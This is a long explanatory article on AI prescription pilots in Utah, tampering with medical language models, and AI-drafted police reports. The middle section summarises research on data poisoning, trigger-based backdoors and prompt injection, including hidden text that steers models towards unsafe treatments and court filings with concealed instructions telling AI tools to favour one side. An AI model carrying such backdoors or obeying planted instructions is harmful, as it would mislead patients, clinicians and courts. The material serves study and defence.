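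In May, the AI policy office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record. It decided against this, partly because ordinary renewals often involve little checking. Doctors covering for colleagues may approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. A strict rule could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

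The office acknowledges the main weakness in this comparison in its memorandum. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's system can do neither. Missing records also matter most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot covers. As a compromise, the office therefore proposed requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and to record the reason if they refuse.

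The case for accepting some risk is that patients are also harmed when they go without their medicines. The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but Pavelle's examples included being unable to afford the drug, which easier renewals do not solve. After three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits, so it is unknown how many missed doses the pilot prevents.

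The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, it would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The state's later slides list the removal of one drug, better access to records, clearer liability terms and outside checks of Doctronic's data. HealthDay later reported that the state had dropped two drugs. The board now has a working group that helps the office review healthcare pilots.

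Security researchers also got Doctronic's public chatbot to give unsafe advice. The company and the state responded that the renewal system was separate and more restricted. The state's status report said that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so a manipulated recommendation would have needed a doctor's approval, but this protection will weaken in the later stages.

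### The October 2026 pilots

Legion Health joined Doctronic in the sandbox with a pilot that covers renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental healthcare. The state then announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026.

Nolla Health's app can write a patient's first prescription for a drug, which Doctronic's system cannot. Adults with mild to moderate acne photograph their faces, and the software scores the severity and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight drugs, all applied to the skin. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system cannot use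 the app, and that Nolla must notify the state of any harm within 24 hours.

August AI's system renews existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic's does, but also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Its first list has about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness uses AI to turn a questionnaire into a diagnosis and a home exercise plan for women with pelvic-floor problems. Physical therapists review the plans in the first stage. Both companies need the state's written approval before they reduce human review.

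Nolla's agreement has the clearest thresholds. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the three agreements, says that in the first stage two physicians review every prescription before it goes out. HealthDay reports that this stage covers 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review all prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. In the last stage, they check a sample of at least 10%. Press accounts differ on how often, but HealthDay and The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, a newswire report that cites the agreement, both say monthly.

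To move to the next stage, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are patients it should send to a doctor because they do not qualify for the drug. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% fall on either side of that threshold, so a great deal depends on how Nolla counts cases in which the two doctors disagree.

The rule on hard stops may be tested on only a few patients, so it may be less strict than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients had a hard stop, only those ten would test whether the app can recognise one. Even if it caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients, by the same calculation as before.

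Still, a small test is easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Fadul hopes to extend the system to patients as young as 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, which carry more serious risks.

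The state also responded to its critics in the new pilots. Nolla met the medical board before it received approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. The state has recruited outside evaluators, including Vega Health, the Coalition for Health AI and a Stanford research centre, to assess companies' evidence and how their products might fail. The state still decides which companies enter the sandbox, and in its slides it asked the board for help with about 40 more proposals.

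The state has also signed framework agreements with two large health systems that let their departments propose pilots. At one of them, University of Utah Health, an AI tool found a note in a young patient's long record that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Jim Hotaling, a surgeon there, told FOX 13 News that doctors confirmed the history and treated the patient for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. The doctors could check the AI's finding with the patient before acting on it.

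### Who is liable

Utah has given up only its own power to act on certain breaches of its rules. Holland & Knight notes that the October agreements do not shield companies or clinicians from liability or lower the professional standard of care. Doctronic's agreement also preserves a patient's right to sue.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always have been $200. The AI policy office argued in May that the company was helping to make clinical decisions and should accept the liability that comes with them. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later slides list clearer liability terms among the changes.

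The responsibility of the clinician whose name appears on an AI prescription is less clear. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal if the doctor relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. This is probably fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it also gives the doctor less reason to look for mistakes. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Mello has criticised Doctronic's agreement for leaving the company's own accountability unclear if the AI's errors injure patients.

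A patient harmed by a renewal should at least have better evidence than Winters or the man with bromide poisoning, because Doctronic must log every decision and the pharmacy will have a record of the prescription. But the agreement exempts the AI system from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them, so an injured patient might have to sue to see the log. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns about, but like the chatbot companies, it may never learn what happened to a patient.

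## Tampering with medical AI models

The doctors who review Utah's AI prescription renewals could easily miss a planted fault that affects only one drug. In experiments, researchers have corrupted medical language models and found that they still scored as well as untouched ones on standard tests. There appears to be no public record of anyone harming a hospital patient this way, but courts in Brazil and the United States have caught people hiding instructions to AI in legal documents.

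An attacker can tamper with a medical AI model before or after it is finished. Data poisoning adds false or misleading examples to the training data, so that the fault becomes part of the model. Prompt injection inserts text into what a finished model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions or treats a false claim as evidence. Poisoning can affect everyone who uses the model, while an injection usually affects only cases where the model reads the planted text.

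### The New York University experiment

In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment on poisoned medical models in *Nature Medicine*. They used the Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation. They then trained models on copies of the Pile in which false text replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. These models repeated more misinformation about the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers about other medical subjects. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, makes clear that the attack was a simulation.

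The team then tried much smaller amounts. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) with vaccine misinformation. This was 0.001% of the training data, or about 2,000 short articles, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the paper's figure of a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that with the same share of misinformation, more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. Neither account gives the error rate of an untouched model, so it is unclear how many of these errors the false articles caused.

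The corrupted models scored about as well as the untouched ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. These benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, and a model can choose the right option yet make a false claim about vaccines in a longer answer. The team also tried to repair the models with further training and more careful instructions, but neither worked.

Checking the answers was more successful. The team wrote software that picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone, the hospital where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, reports that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, missing about one item in 12. The figure doesn't measure how often the check flagged correct statements. The check also couldn't catch a corrupted assistant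 that left out a warning.

### How much false text an attacker needs

Alber's team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that poisoned articles must make up the same share of the larger training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for some faults, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

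The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. While 100 documents were not enough, 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

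This result may not apply to medical misinformation. When a phrase appears only in the planted documents, nothing else in the training data contradicts them, whereas accurate articles about vaccines contradict the false ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex faults need more documents. They also did not test whether the fault survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Their study shows that a large training set protects a model less than its size suggests, but it does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a current commercial assistant.

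### Faults that appear only on a trigger

A backdoor is a planted fault that stays inactive until the model meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a topic. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with small models that answer quiz questions. Normally, a model gives the correct answer even if the user suggests a wrong one, and it gets about 88% of questions right. When the trigger phrase appears, it agrees with the user's wrong suggestion almost every time. Its score without the phrase stays the same, so a tester who did not know the phrase would see nothing unusual.

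The trigger can also be a subject that comes up naturally. In one set of models in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was a famous person, and the models wrote negatively about that person whenever a prompt concerned them. An attacker can also target specific medical facts. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's internal weights to insert chosen false facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed this with 1,025 false facts.

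Ordinary errors also cluster around some drugs and patients, but nobody arranges them to avoid detection. If 1 case in 1,000 triggers a planted fault and a hospital tests the assistant on 500 random past cases, the chance that none of them triggers it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and test sizes.

| How often the trigger occurs | Missed by 500 cases | Missed by 1,000 cases | Missed by 3,000 cases |
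|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| Never in the test cases | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures hold only if the reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If the trigger is a phrase that never occurs in the hospital's past cases, testing on more of those cases will not reveal the fault.

A hospital could improve its chances of detecting tampering by choosing test cases deliberately. Asking the model about every drug the hospital stocks would probably expose a fault triggered by a drug's name, though not one triggered by an arbitrary phrase. But an arbitrary phrase would not normally appear in patients' records, so the attacker would have to insert it into the record of each intended victim. To harm many patients without that effort, an attacker would need a trigger that occurs naturally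 in records, which is easier for testers to find.

When many hospitals share one supplier's model, each may see too few bad answers to notice a fault. If 100 hospitals each used the model in 10,000 cases a year, a fault triggered in 1 case in 1,000 would affect about 1,000 patients a year, but only about ten at each hospital. Doctors there might attribute ten bad answers to ordinary error, and the pattern would emerge only if the hospitals combined their records. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review of 41 security studies, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate that a poisoned model from one supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions and go unnoticed for more than a year. These estimates rest on expert judgement because the review found no actual incidents to measure.

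### Text planted where an assistant will read it

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for assistants that search documents or act on a user's behalf. An attacker can inject a prompt without changing the model, by placing text in a web page, clinical note or other document that the model will read. Security researchers had already gotten Doctronic's public chatbot to give unsafe advice, and larger experiments have since measured how often planted text changes medical advice.

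*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in 216 simulated conversations with patients. In half of them, the researchers added hidden text that promoted an unsuitable treatment, sometimes citing invented studies. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94%) and gave unsafe advice in four of the 108 unaltered ones.

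In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested whether altered messages could get three leading models to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They assumed that malicious software in the patient's browser could change messages before they reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. An attacker with that much control might also be able to change the answer on the patient's screen, in which case a more resistant model would not help.

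In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked whether a team of AI agents would be less easily swayed than a single model by text in a patient's record. In one example, the agents correctly recommended a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV, but withdrew the recommendation after the researchers added a note claiming that experts agreed on reassurance instead.

Across eight kinds of planted text, teams of Llama 3.3 agents switched from the right answer to the attacker's answer in 61% of cases, compared with 52% for a single Llama model. With a newer model, Qwen3.8, teams switched in 22% to 27% of cases and a single model in 29%. Teams gave little protection because every agent read the same altered record, so no agent's vote was based on the original. These were open models that a hospital could run itself, and the leading models in Lee's study are now a year old,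 so neither study shows how well the best current assistants would resist tampering.

Planted medical text has also fooled chatbots outside the laboratory. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog entries and two papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting it as real. The papers included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included a statement that it was entirely made up. This happened so quickly that at least some of the chatbots had probably found the papers through a web search rather than in training. Some scientists also cited the papers.

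### Who would do it, and who has

Abtahi and colleagues suggest who might gain from a corrupted medical model. A drug company could steer doctors towards its products, an insurer could reduce claims by making patients' conditions seem less urgent, and a rival could damage a hospital's reputation. Others might want to harm a particular group of patients. The access they would need varies. Anyone can post false articles online, although they cannot be sure a developer will use them. If a hospital trains a model on its own records, laboratory staff, data analysts and others who routinely add to those records could poison the model without breaking into any system.

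Companies are already trying to manipulate AI assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft warns that the same method could bias health advice, but it counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. Increasing sales is a more obvious motive for tampering than injuring strangers, and a slight bias towards a product would attract less attention than dangerous advice. In Lee's experiment, the models recommended red ginseng in all 45 conversations where the planted text promoted it for conditions such as diabetes, cancer and bleeding.

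The documented attempts to influence an official decision were made in court cases. On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut civil case, filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text on a white background telling any AI system reading it to favour his position. According to Ifrah Law, this appears to be the first confirmed attempt of its kind against a US court. The judge, Walter Spader, noticed the odd formatting. 404 Media reports that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have worked there. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the court withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically.

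Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a Brazilian case in which two lawyers hid text in a petition, instructing the court's AI tools not to challenge it, regardless of any other instructions. The court found the text and fined the lawyers.

Neither case shows that an injection changed a ruling, and there appears to be no confirmed case of tampering with a language model in a hospital. This is somewhat reassuring given how many clinicians now use these assistants, but a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake and might never be discovered. Attempts at prompt injection will almost certainly continue, because they take little effort and no technical skill. A commercial model could in principle be poisoned to harm selected patients, but nobody has shown that the poisoning would survive a leading developer's full training process.

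### Defences

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can look for poisoned data before training, limit its influence during training or examine the finished model. Screening can miss harmful data, although it seems the most direct approach. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset can look harmless alone and still cause a fault when combined with clean data.

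In the researchers' main experiment, the suspect data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers that a model instructed to answer in German wrote for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. But a model trained on these lists and 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

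Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists supplied a contrast. When every example mentioned Michael, nothing in the data linked the name to anything in particular. Once the data included other users' lists, the name became the best predictor of how the lists differed. A supplier that tests each new batch of data separately could therefore miss a fault that appears only after it combines the batches.

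Examining the finished model is also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models with known backdoors and tried to recover the triggers. Three automated search methods never found one. Testing a long list of candidate words worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and a real inspector would have to guess it. They also found that many poisoned models were unusually easy to prompt into breaking their safety rules in general, which could serve as a warning sign. Their methods require access to the model's weights, which a hospital renting a commercial assistant does not have.

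Hospitals have more control over what happens when the assistant is in use. Sakib and colleagues found that a model that had just been fooled by planted text rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked to compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results. They therefore built a defence that separates a record into findings and judgements, checks each judgement against the findings, and removes unsupported ones before the model decides again. On multiple-choice questions, this cut the attacks' success rate to between 4% and 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered cases. On open-ended questions, 12% to 20% of answers were still harmful, compared with 27% to 33% without the defence. The method relies on the findings being genuine, so a forged test result would probably be harder to catch than a forged opinion.

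Another proposal is to compare answers from several suppliers' models and have a clinician investigate when they disagree. Abtahi's team recommends this but acknowledges that nobody has validated its version in clinics. Comparing models should work best when only one company's model is faulty. If several companies trained on the same poisoned dataset, their models could all give the same wrong answer.

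### Police and court assistants

Much of this research applies beyond medicine because Souly, Hughes and Clarke studied general language models. A police or court assistant built on such a model could also have a backdoor, and the same calculation about rare triggers would apply. The Brazilian case shows that people will try to manipulate a court's AI tools. How often they would succeed, and how much harm would follow, can only be inferred from the medical experiments.

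Prompt injection may be a bigger problem in criminal justice than in medicine. The two sides in a trial want opposite outcomes, and each submits documents that the other side and the court must read, while patients and doctors usually want the same outcome. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge's thought exercise about hidden text, Schlegel asks whether a court's software might process one document while the judge reads another. A court can reduce that risk by giving the assistant only the text visible on the page, but this would not stop a persuasive false claim in the visible text.

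A backdoor tied to a person's name would be especially dangerous. Some models in Hughes's study disparaged one famous person, and an assistant might similarly slant every summary about a particular suspect, though nobody has reported this in a police force. The knowledge-graph check would help little, because no database of established facts records what happened during a particular arrest. An officer or lawyer would have to compare the summary with the original statement or recording.

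## Police reports and medical notes drafted from recordings

When software drafts a record from a recording, somebody can usually check the draft against it, at least for a while. Axon's Draft One does this for police reports, and medical products called AI scribes do it for clinic notes. A person edits and signs each draft. Draft One saved police officers no measurable time in a randomised trial. In a later experiment, supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate than ordinary ones but approved both equally often.

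### From recording to signature

Producing a Draft One report takes five steps, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* and *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the paper that reports the trial.

1. The officer stops recording, and the camera uploads the audio.
2. Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes after the recording ends, the officer can ask for a draft.
3. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether anyone was arrested.
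4. The software sends the transcript, those details and Axon's own instructions to a language model, which writes a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill. In the trial, the model was GPT-4.
5. The officer corrects the draft, fills the gaps, confirms that the report is accurate and submits it. A supervisor then reviews it.

The officer does not write the instructions in the fourth step, but they shape every draft, as the forensic-science podcast Just Science points out in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). In KSL's *AI revolution*, an Axon representative says that the company has in effect turned off the model's creativity and told it to keep to what the camera captured. This should reduce outright invention, but the model still selects what to include, attributes statements to speakers and connects the events.

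Code Four, a report-drafting product that police in Heber City, Utah, have tested, analyses the video as well as the audio. Other products ask the officer to type in the facts or answer questions aloud. Arizona's state police use one of these, called Truleo, and the disclosure on one of their reports stated that all the facts in the report came from the officer's account.

An AI scribe works much like Draft One. A phone or microphone records the consultation, software transcribes it, and a language model sorts the conversation into the usual parts of a clinical note, such as symptoms, examination findings and plan. The clinician then edits the note and signs it into the patient's record.

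### Where errors enter

The first errors come from transcription. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that transcription is less reliable for people who have an accent or speak African-American Vernacular English. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group that opposes police use of these tools, warns that the language model may compound these mistakes. The model can turn a garbled transcript into a fluent sentence, giving the officer no reason to suspect an error. In a clinic, transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" would more than triple the recorded dose.

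When people talk over each other, the software may assign words to the wrong speaker. A police report could present a bystander's remark as a suspect's admission, or a medical note could record a daughter's asthma as her father's.

In the best-known error, Draft One picked up audio from *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that a Heber City officer had turned into a frog. The officer caught the error before submitting the report, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the error could have been much harder to spot.

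Draft One also leaves out anything nobody said aloud. The digital-rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that it works from dialogue and does not use the video. An officer who sees a knife on a table has to mention it during the incident or add it to the draft afterwards. Adams's team trained officers to describe their actions and observations while recording, though an officer in the middle of a struggle will probably say little of use. A doctor who examines a patient's abdomen in silence likewise has to add the findings to the note afterwards.

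Finally, the model can add an explanation that its source does not support. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave a model information about an assault in which the victim was not taken to a medical facility. The source gave no reason, but the model wrote that the victim had refused to go. A prosecutor might take that to mean the injuries were minor.

An Australian test produced a more serious error. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an October report by Australia's ABC News on police who tried Draft One on a past case involving a person with a hidden firearm. According to the draft, this person had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that".

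The reviewing officer noticed the contradiction, and nobody was at risk because the case was over. In a live case, a prior threat to kill and a hidden gun would be strong grounds for keeping somebody in custody. The false line was plausible, so an officer who had forgotten that part of the conversation could easily have signed it.

### Time saved

Axon promotes Draft One mainly as a way to save time. In the company's 2024 press release, an officer at a department testing the product reported an 82% cut in the time spent on reports. An Axon representative later told KSL that police were cutting that time by about half.

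Police have good reason to want AI to draft their reports. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four. Phoenix began a three-month AI pilot on 1 October 2026 because it is short of officers. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program* (2026) quotes Ann O'Brien, the councillor who pushed for the pilot, as saying that every hour of paperwork is an hour not spent answering calls.

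Adams and colleagues tested whether Draft One, which drafts police reports from recordings, saves officers time. In Manchester, New Hampshire, they randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when each officer opened and submitted a report. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference in how long the two groups took. They also compared the two groups before and after the tool's introduction, using 6,084 reports from a full year, and again found no significant difference.

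The researchers' main estimate is too imprecise to be worth much alone. Reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. They had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the actual one was above 500. Some officers had probably left reports open for many hours, perhaps between shifts, and the log included all of that time.

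The paper's other estimates are more useful because very long reports affect them less.

| Estimate | Effect of Draft One | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, in minutes | 30 fewer | 107 fewer to 48 more |
| All reports, as a percentage | 2% less time | 20% less to 20% more |
| Reports under four hours | 2 minutes more | 6 fewer to 10 more |
| Reports under one hour | 0.4 minutes more | 3 fewer to 4 more |

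The trial therefore rules out a cut of close to 82% in the time taken to write a whole report, but it does not rule out a modest saving. Axon's figure might still be right for the narrative alone. If Draft One cut the time spent writing the narrative by 82% and the time for the whole report by no more than 20%, the narrative would have to account for at most about a quarter of the total time.

That is possible, because officers must also enter data on every person they spoke to and every item they collected. Adams's team adds that many officers already use templates for common offences, so a draft with blanks to fill in may not differ much from how they usually write reports.

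When Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype*, 48% of those with Draft One still said that it saved them time. Some may have been right, since an average can hide gains for some officers and losses for others. Three weeks into a pilot in Warren, Michigan, Police Commissioner Eric Hawkins told WXYZ (*Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*) that Draft One was helping weaker writers a great deal but skilled writers only a little, though he had no trial results.

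The trial took place in one department in 2024, and the officers' training was mainly a 17-minute video. Newer models should need fewer corrections, and officers may get quicker with practice. But a better model won't reduce the data entry, and officers will still have to read each draft and compare it with what happened.

Other police forces have had mixed results. According to EFF, Anchorage dropped Draft One partly because reviewing its reports took up the time officers had saved. Manchester also gave it up in 2024, according to Techdirt. In England, Hertfordshire's force tested a different tool that turns recorded video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the statements were harder to read than officers' own and that some contained hallucinations. The tool also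 added 18.5 minutes to each incident. An officer in Heber City, however, said that Code Four saved six to eight hours a week.

Canada's federal police in British Columbia gave 380 people access to Draft One between August 2025 and January 2026. CTV News' *AI is imperfect* reports that they wrote about 800 reports with it, or roughly two each. Officers would presumably have used the tool more if they had found that it halved their paperwork, unless the pilot restricted its use.

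AI scribes seem to save doctors a little time. In a research summary that the ACLU published, Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in which clinicians with scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or less than 3%, and did no less work after hours. They had also chosen to take part, so they may have been the clinicians who expected to benefit most. A scribe could still be worthwhile if it lets a doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard, which a log of working time would not measure.

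Time saved is an ambiguous measure of success for these products. An officer or doctor can save time because the draft is good or because they did not check it properly. Manchester's result may even be a good sign, if officers used the time they saved to edit carefully.

### How supervisors rated the reports

Supporters of Draft One also argue that it produces better reports. Axon ran its own study, in which experts scored narratives from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones Draft One had drafted. According to Police Magazine, the drafted narratives scored at least as well as officers' own on all five measures, which Axon lists as completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. Axon did not ask the experts to score accuracy.

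Adams and a group of researchers asked about accuracy in a later experiment. They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports. The supervisors made 354 evaluations without knowing which reports involved AI, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. Supervisors rated them about the same as ordinary reports in overall quality but lower in accuracy. The estimated difference in accuracy ratings would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

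This is suggestive but not strong evidence. The *p*-value for accuracy was 0.038, but accuracy was one of six scores. If the tool had no effect and the scores were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would be 1 − 0.962⁶, or about 21%. All six scores were lower for the AI-assisted reports. Under the same assumptions, all six would differ in the same direction about 3% of the time. Neither calculation is exact, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several scores at once. The supervisors also gave their impressions of accuracy rather than counting errors.

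It is more worrying that supervisors approved about 22% of reports at the first attempt whether or not AI had helped to write them, even though they thought the AI-assisted reports were less complete and less accurate. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers can spot weaknesses in a polished report. But the approval rates suggest that noticing those weaknesses did not make supervisors more likely to send a report back.

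Some prosecutors like the reports. The undersheriff of Kent County, Michigan, where deputies use AI only for non-violent offences, told WXYZ that prosecutors find the AI-assisted reports more thorough. In Boulder, Colorado, the police chief started with minor incidents and extended Draft One to every kind of case after district attorneys praised the reports, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office. A report based on a full transcript may well include details that a tired officer would leave out, but a prosecutor cannot tell from the report alone whether those details are true.

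### Planted errors as a test of reading

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The Federation of American Scientists says the officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The order of events can matter just as much, since a search may be lawful only if the suspect consented first. This was a university exercise, and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI-written text. On a real case, they would also have had their own memory of the incident.

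Axon tries to make officers read their drafts by planting obvious errors in them. In a demonstration for WXYZ, Draft One wrote that the main suspect had been cleared by "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". The officer has to find and delete such lines before submitting the report, and in Phoenix every draft contains one.

Planting errors in a draft report can catch an officer who signs without reading. Spotting them is much weaker evidence that the officer has checked the facts, because anybody who skims the page will notice an error such as a time loop. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same objection, arguing that the planted errors do not resemble the mistakes a model is likely to make.

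More realistic errors would do more than test attention. Software engineers sometimes plant faults in a program to estimate how many genuine ones their testers have missed, and a police department could do the same. Let *d* be the share of planted errors that officers remove, and *c* the number of genuine errors they correct. Then:

genuine errors remaining ≈ *c* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

If officers removed 80% of the planted errors and corrected 40 genuine ones, about ten genuine errors would remain. This estimate is reliable only if planted and genuine errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted errors were obvious ones, such as time loops, and officers removed 99% of them, the same calculation would give fewer than one remaining genuine error, however many subtle ones the officers had missed.

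Axon could count the corrections, because it already offers a programme that compares drafts with submitted reports (Axon, 2025). But that comparison reveals only the errors that officers caught. Planting realistic errors is also risky, because the software would have to remove any that the officer missed before they entered the official record. A simpler approach is to compare a sample of finished reports with the footage, as Boulder's police tried to do each month.

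Police departments can also weaken the safeguards. According to Axon's guide, administrators can configure them. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), which discusses a Mother Jones investigation, describes departments that turned them off. In Warren, officers need to write only 10% of each narrative. Hawkins accepted that AI was doing most of the writing but stressed that officers must attest that the result reflects what they saw.

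Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, warned police chiefs in 2026 that an officer may check the first few AI-drafted reports line by line but stop looking closely after dozens of good ones. His talk, reported in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, describes automation bias without using the term.

### The Arizona rulings

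In November 2026, a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man accused of drunk driving because it could not tell what AI had contributed to the police report. A state trooper had arrested him on 29 October, alleging that he was driving at about 100 miles an hour. Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that the trooper also described a smell of alcohol, several open containers and all six signs of intoxication in a roadside test.

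The report ended with a disclosure that Truleo had helped generate it and that all its facts came from the officer's account. Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner who heard the case, had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed a crime. Fenzel pointed out that the officer's original account was not attached. The court therefore could not tell whether the officer or the AI had written the factual allegations, and could not determine probable cause.

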